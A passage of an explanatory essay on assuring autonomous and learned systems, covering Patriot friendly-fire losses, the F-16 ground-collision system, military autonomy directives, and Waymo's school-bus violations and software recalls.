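Detector A has the better average, 95%, because the opponent rarely used nets in the recordings. If the opponent discovers A's weakness, it will put nets on all its vehicles, and A will then find fewer than half of them. If the mix of conditions among vehicles without nets stays the same, A is the better choice only while fewer than about 16% of all vehicles have nets.

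Real opponents don't have the table, and nets cost money. Most of the altered signs that researchers tried on commercial cars also failed, perhaps because the researchers had to design them on other models. But an opponent who captures a drone can try nets on the real detector until one works.

The army can't easily fill in the last column itself, because its testers may not think of the opponent's best trick. *Breaking and Fixing Autonomous Cyber-Physical Tactical Systems*, a set of US Naval Research Laboratory slides by Bharadwaj, cites a study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences against altered inputs. The defences' inventors had already tried to break them with attacks designed for the purpose.

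### Scarce data and the cost of holding fire

An army can't collect data from a war that hasn't started, and its enemies hide their newest equipment. According to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023), test-set accuracy is especially likely to cause overconfidence in systems that must operate where an enemy is active.

Missions change too. A robotaxi company can stay in one city until its cars are ready for another, but an army may have to move its equipment to a new country within weeks. It may also give old equipment a new job. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, was designed to shoot down aircraft, but the US Army has used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the Gulf War of 1991.

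A robotaxi that is unsure what it has detected can often stop, while an air-defence crew that holds its fire may let a missile through. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an approaching object is a missile that will kill 50 people, and a 95% chance that it is a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. The expected number of deaths is

holding fire: 0.05 × 50 = 2.5

firing, if the interceptor always hits: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

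Firing causes fewer deaths on average, even though the target is almost certainly a friend. If the chance of a missile is only 3%, holding fire causes an average of 1.5 deaths and firing causes 1.94, so the crew should hold its fire. The right decision can therefore depend on a difference of two percentage points in a probability that nobody can measure before the war.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

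Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot crews also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

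In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so one was shot down for every 20,500 sorties. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, which is the false-alarm problem on a large scale. The Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen.

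The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes several separate problems involved in the Tornado's loss on 22 March.

The battery's radar tracked the Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, but the battery had little information from anyone else. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Defense Science Board found the same weakness across the air-defence network, where systems could not reliably share tracks or work out which tracks belonged to the same aircraft.

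**Identification.** Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio query. The Tornado's device did not answer. British investigators thought its power supply had probably failed, and found that some power failures might give the crew no warning. The crew had a procedure for flying without the device, but could use it only if they knew about the fault. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query, although a power failure might have prevented a reply to that too. The Board reported that the encrypted system performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises.

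Patriot's computer compared each track with programmed criteria, so this was not a failure of machine learning. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met these criteria, and the rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. If they had waited, its changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had little practice in spotting false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports, quoting an army briefing, that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that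 some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had faded.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation blamed the Tornado's failed identification device and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules. This is fair to the crew but explains the accident poorly, because the rules were part of the problem. Hawley traced the problem through years of development. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but its developers never fully fixed this, and the warning did not reach the people who trained the crews. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had also increased confidence in the system. More testing would have helped little unless someone acted on the results.

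The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would have helped in a war with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. But it accepted that the automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, when a crew may have no time to consider each target. People are also poor at catching rare mistakes by a machine that is usually right.

Friendly fire still occurs, but it is unclear from public accounts of recent cases whether automation played a part. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) also reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024.

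### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has had much more success with a narrower system. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It works much like the Simplex architecture, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

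Its designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would have switched off a system that pulled up needlessly, and a needless pull-up near another aircraft could itself cause an accident.

The second requirement means waiting until almost the last moment. Take an F-16 diving at 250 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, which loses 125 metres of height every second. If it needs one second to roll upright, that costs 125 metres. It then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, which leaves about 40 m/s² to bend its path once gravity has taken its share. The path is an arc with a radius of 250² ÷ 40 ≈ 1,560 metres, and levelling out costs another

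1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres

The system therefore has to act at about 335 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. At 800 metres, a pilot may be diving on purpose to attack a target.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out while his instructor was calling him over the radio. By 2019 officials credited it with saving seven pilots in six aircraft, and the total later passed ten. Some of those pilots might have recovered or ejected in time without it, but an unconscious pilot could not have.

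Auto GCAS is unusually easy to assure. The ground doesn't move and isn't disguised. Surveyors can check the map in peacetime, though the system can't avoid a mast that is missing from it. Engineers can state exactly what the system should do, and if it does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than without it. Patriot can't rely on a "do no harm" rule in the same way, because doing nothing may let a missile through.

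### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its Assured Autonomy programme to provide similar confidence in machines with learned components. As Ellis and colleagues describe it, the programme combined mathematical proof during design with monitoring during operation.

In one demonstration, a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) surrounded the network with several different monitors and with simpler components that engineers could verify. The complete system kept the simulated aircraft safe even when the network was defective. The work later moved on to a flight test of a network for avoiding other aircraft, again with monitors.

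In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used DARPA funding to study a model racing car steered by a neural network that used lidar readings. They found that the best verification tools could handle about 40 lidar beams, while the car's real lidar had more than a thousand. The networks that passed verification also tended to drive safely where the real surroundings resembled the mathematical model, but real lidar readings contained faults that this model left out.

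These results support the use of monitors around a learned component, at least for one well-defined task. They are weaker evidence that monitors would work on a battlefield, because nobody in the demonstrations was trying to deceive the network and its monitors together. If an opponent can make a tank look like an ordinary truck, a familiarity monitor has nothing unusual to detect.

### What the American directive requires

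The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean approving every shot.

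The directive requires testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and its definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys and jamming. It also recognises the drawbacks of inaction, stating that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". After the first operational tests, developers must test every change to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The directive sets no numerical limits, but it makes one of the Pentagon's under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

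Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it is fielded. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must confirm, among other things, that the tests covered possible enemy actions, that operators can understand the controls, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where forces use the weapon. The weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially.

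The approval requirement has large exceptions. Weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify, although the testing rules would still apply to it. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Tornado's loss supports this. The crew that shot it down made the decision to fire, but they had a minute to decide and had learned to trust the computer's classification.

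A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is a sensible legal rule, since software cannot be prosecuted. But the Patriot crew followed their training and rules, so holding operators responsible would not have fixed the criteria or the missing communications.

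A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, warned that people routinely confuse the classes of autonomous weapon and that this can lead to dangerous oversights.

### Equipment that is safe and people who use it safely

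British forces divide safety assurance into two parts. Equipment must be "safe to operate", which engineers show with a safety case, and people must "operate safely", which depends on training and on their commanding officer. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues) compares this with civilian roads, where a car needs a test certificate and its driver needs a licence. Senior officers called duty holders, whose role dates from the Nimrod Review, are personally responsible for the risk to life. The greater the risk, the more senior the duty holder who must accept it. A commander can knowingly break a safety rule for a justified military purpose but is accountable for doing so.

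The arrangement makes it clear who can refuse a risk. But a system can formally meet both requirements and still be unsafe in use. This happened with Patriot when a crew who followed their training relied on criteria that were too broad. Learned components make the division even less clear, because a model learns from its training data some of what a person would learn from instructors. Spayne and colleagues point out that organisations set up to train people aren't equipped to check such data, and that the usual software certification isn't suited to checking it either.

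Researchers have proposed a third requirement, that an autonomous system be "safe to operate itself safely", as judged by specialists. They were still testing the idea in interviews, and expect some systems never to meet it. In 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, most participants confused automated systems with autonomous ones, so deciding which systems need the extra check could be difficult.

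Britain's main policy for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. JSP 936 requires defence organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks, refer the more serious ones to senior decision-makers, and plan verification and validation across the system's life. The policy gives specific people a duty to ask for evidence about the model but leaves them to judge how much is enough.

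### Fielding early or testing longer

Assurance needs evidence that others can inspect, but armed forces have good reason to hide some of it. If an army published the table of detectors, its opponent would know to buy nets. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Secrecy makes independent inspectors inside the government more important, because outsiders can't inspect the hidden evidence.

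In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and stop using contractors. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but under Directive 3000.09 the office approves the operational test plans for major weapons and judges whether the testing was rigorous.

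Meanwhile, the government wants weapons sooner. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum calls for adopting AI faster while ensuring that deployed systems are robust and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as putting fast adoption ahead of cautious governance. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that Hegseth issued guidance in November to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons. Such weapons can face the same problem as Patriot, because most objects in the air near a friendly base or city are harmless.

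There is a serious case for fielding military systems quickly. American and Swedish engineers flight-tested an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on an F-16 in 1998, 16 years before the US Air Force fielded one. Once in service, it saved more than one pilot a year, so pilots probably died because of the delay, even if some of it was unavoidable. The results of long tests can also go out of date. If an opponent changes its camouflage every three months and a test programme takes two years, the results will apply to camouflage that has since been replaced several times. Some of the data that developers need also exist only in combat zones.

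Early trials can reveal faults while their consequences are still small. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy drone boat had stalled during a test off California and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. Nobody was on board. The same faults could have killed someone in a crowded harbour, which is a reason to run such trials early and well away from other people.

But combat experience is a weaker test than it seems. By the exposure formula, nine successful engagements in a row show only that Patriot's failure rate against such missiles was probably below 28%, and they don't test whether it will fire on friendly aircraft. Early fielding also doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct a known fault, since Patriot still had one in 2003 after about two decades in service. An enemy that finds a weakness in a learned detector can exploit it in every copy until the army replaces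 the software.

The argument for early fielding is therefore strongest when the job is narrow and a mistake does little harm, as with an unarmed supply vehicle on a closed road. For a weapon that has to pick out missiles among thousands of friendly flights, an army can field the sensors and software first and withhold permission to fire. If Patriot's software had only logged its classifications during exercises, every friendly aircraft it labelled as a missile would have been a warning that harmed no one. But Patriot's operational tests had already produced such warnings, so someone also needs the authority to keep the weapon from firing until its developers have dealt with them.

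## Keeping assurance valid after deployment

Suppose the official approves the harbour shuttle. Its safety case may be sound that day, but it covers only the current software, sensors and route, and the people who currently use that route. All of these change while the shuttle is in service.

Sensor wear can make a system less safe even when its software hasn't changed. In the night test, the model detected 93% of pedestrians in single pictures. If its misses are independent, the probability that it misses the same person in all five pictures is 0.07⁵, or about 1 in 600,000. A scratched lens cover then lowers the detection rate to 88%. The probability of five misses becomes 0.12⁵, or about 1 in 40,000, which is about 15 times as high and exceeds the operator's limit of 1 in 100,000.

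People also adapt to the machine. If 20 people a day walk into the shuttle's lane and it fails to stop for 1 in 100,000 of them, it will fail about once every 14 years. If people come to expect that it will always stop, and 100 a day step out in front of it, it will fail about once every three years, even though its perception hasn't changed. Some adaptation improves safety. Atlanta's school district has urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop, according to Education Week (2026).

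*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes how a fixed medical model gradually becomes less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions change. Developers therefore have to update the model, and every update raises doubts about whether the evidence for the previous version still applies.

### Sixteen million miles per version

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive 16 million miles with each version if the company released a new one every four weeks. By the exposure formula, covering that distance without a death would show only that the version's rate is probably below 19 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate. A version as deadly as the average driver would have an 84% chance of completing four weeks without a death.

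Counting injuries is a faster way to detect a more dangerous version. At the rate in Waymo's September figures, a version would have about 11 crashes with a reported injury in 16 million miles, compared with about 60 for human drivers. A version with twice Waymo's rate would have about 22. An alarm set at 17 crashes would detect that version 87% of the time, and would give a false alarm for about one in twenty versions whose rate had not risen. A company can therefore detect a large increase in injuries within one version's lifetime, but only after people have been hurt.

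### When old evidence carries over

Developers can reply that a new version is mostly the old one, so its record shouldn't start from zero. Whether they are right depends on how much the update changes:

new death rate ≤ old death rate + d × h

Here d is how often, per mile, the new version behaves differently from the old one, and h is the probability that such a difference causes a death the old version would have avoided. If the two versions differ once every 1,000 miles, h must be below about 1 in 90,000 to keep the added risk below the human death rate. Showing that by observation would take about 275,000 differences without such a death. If they differ only once in 10 million miles, h can be as high as 1 in 9.

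The old evidence carries over if developers can find the situations where the new version behaves differently and show that the differences are harmless or very rare. This is realistic for a corrected speed limit on a map, but much harder for a retrained network, because training can change millions of parameters at once. Developers can compare both versions on old recordings, but these contain only situations the fleet has already met and don't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

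Small doubts about each update also add up. In the least favourable case in Zhao and colleagues' method, the car is either about 100 times safer than human drivers or slightly worse than them. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that it is safer. If each update has a 1% chance of turning a safer car into a worse one, driving 16 million miles without a death after an update roughly restores the confidence lost. If the chance is 5%, confidence falls to 76% after a year of 13 updates, even if nobody dies.

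Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its updates have not made the cars more dangerous overall. Waymo (2026) pointed out that its results stayed consistent while it added airports and merged its Bay Area service areas. In Atlanta, which was new to the analysis, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. But a fault confined to one rare situation may not show up in an average like this, particularly if it hasn't yet caused a crash.

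### Waymo and the school buses

Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every US state. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to stop them obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car drove on. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A change elsewhere in the software had made the old feature dangerous, so a good record with school buses before the release did not show how the cars would behave afterwards.

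On 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that there had probably been similar incidents, given that the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week. Waymo's engineers had noticed their cars passing school buses more often, and they identified the fault that month. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

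Waymo told Austin's school district on 5 November that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), which counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving when children travel to and from school. Four days later, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo would pause, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

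Some of the five cars may not have had the fix yet. That explanation no longer applied by 1 December, when Waymo received its 20th citation, as Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service. The recall it filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was the November update, which all of those vehicles already had.

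Some evidence suggested that the update might not be enough. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations either had another cause or were still unexplained. The district recorded four more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

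The January violation had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's judgement about blocking buses could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and the remote worker made the error.

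Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's 24 citations were a tiny share of the more than 7,000 that Austin had issued for passing its buses. The district countered that about 98% of the drivers it cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. The first comparison is unfair because Waymo has only a small share of the traffic, and the second because Waymo operates many cars. The useful figure is the fraction of encounters with a stopped bus in which a car passes it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of these encounters, the software version at each incident, and every relevant design change since March 2020.

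On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says most occurred after 17 November 2025. NHTSA treats the total as confidential.

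Although most of the incidents happened after the fix, the rate per mile may have fallen considerably, because Waymo's fleet drove several times as far in the following year as it had between the August release and the fix. But the incidents show that Waymo was wrong in December to call its fixes sufficient.

Waymo responded to the query that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March". If that is right, something probably did improve, because even one citation a fortnight would have made about ten in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query. But not every event leads to a citation. The first event that Waymo traced to the August release, for example, did not.

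### Tests built from past failures

In June 2026, Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had made quick fixes for school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, and that further incidents had followed each one. He asked why anyone should trust the next fix. Releasing a fix quickly can be reasonable, since a slower one would have left every car with the August fault for longer, but it is hard to know whether a quick fix works.

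The usual check is a regression test. Engineers turn each past failure into a simulated scene, and every later version has to pass it. This takes few resources and prevents old faults from returning unnoticed. The tests could have caught the August fault in advance if they had included a car waiting behind a school bus and had run the whole driving software, not just the part that changed.

But regression tests cover only the failures somebody has already seen. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated its November fix before installing it, but the violations continued. Engineers building a test from the September failures would have had no reason to include a remote worker who gives the wrong answer. Developers can widen the tests by varying the scene, for example by adding other cars driving past the bus. They can also hide some scenes from the engineers who write the fix, so that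 those engineers can't tune it to the tests.

### Staged release

A staged release puts a new version on a few cars first, which limits the harm if it is faulty. It works well for common problems. For rare ones, a small group of cars may not meet the problem in time. Austin's cars averaged 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo had given a release with that violation rate to 5% of them for four weeks, the chance of seeing even one violation would have been

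1 − exp(−1.5 × 0.05 × 4) = 26%

The August release reached the fleet gradually and became widespread only in mid-September, but the first violation Waymo traced to it came on 22 September. A rollout stage during the school holidays would not test how the software behaves around school buses. Staging also delays repairs, as happened in Austin in November, so a safety fix may justify a faster rollout than a new feature.

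### Early-warning indicators

Companies can learn more from events that come before harm. UL 4600 calls measures of these events safety performance indicators, and each one tests a claim in the safety case. Suppose a company claims that its cars pass no more than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, and its cars meet 2,000 stopped buses a week. Two passes in a week would be normal. If the claim were true, ten would happen only about once in 20,000 weeks, so the claim would almost certainly be false.

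The school-bus case supports this method. Waymo found the August fault because the rate of passes had gone up. Crash statistics could not have revealed it, since there had been no collisions. The case also shows how an indicator can fail. If the company's count had relied on the remote worker's "No", the January pass would have looked correct, but cameras on the bus recorded what had happened. Companies therefore need some information from outside their own systems. They also need to be able to find the relevant events in their data, which Tesla said it could not do consistently for crashes in poor visibility.

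When developers update a safety case from field data, an indicator that exceeds its limit reopens the claim, and the operator has to restrict the service until new evidence supports the claim again. Austin's district asked for this kind of restriction. Waymo had an argument against it, because many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who have about five times as many injury crashes. But Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops at those hours, which would have disrupted passengers much less than a full pause. Direct evidence that updated safety cases prevent accidents is as scarce as it is for safety cases in general.

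### Change plans approved in advance

Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device that uses AI can submit a plan for future updates with its original marketing application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, though other changes may still need one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol with acceptance criteria for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

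Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on a locked test set with no patients from the training data. In patient subgroups, it also had to be non-inferior to the old version, meaning no worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

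The subgroups matter because a model can pass overall while getting worse for one of them. Suppose the harbour shuttle's makers test an old and a new model on the same 10,000 night pictures. The new model finds 160 pedestrians the old one missed, but misses 150 the old one found. Its measured detection rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, and allowing for chance, its true rate is probably no more than 0.2 points below the old model's. It therefore passes a test that allows a drop of up to one point. Yet all 150 new misses could be people in wheelchairs. A separate score for wheelchair users would reveal this, but the makers would have to think of computing one.

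Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had one. Fibresolve shows that a company can follow such a plan, but nobody has established that devices with plans stay safer than devices without them.

The European Union is considering similar plans. Their main limit, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out, is that they cover only changes the maker can foresee when it applies. In cars, one change can also affect behaviour in a seemingly unrelated situation. A plan for Waymo's August release would have prevented the violations only if its acceptance criteria for a change in prediction had included waiting for a school bus.
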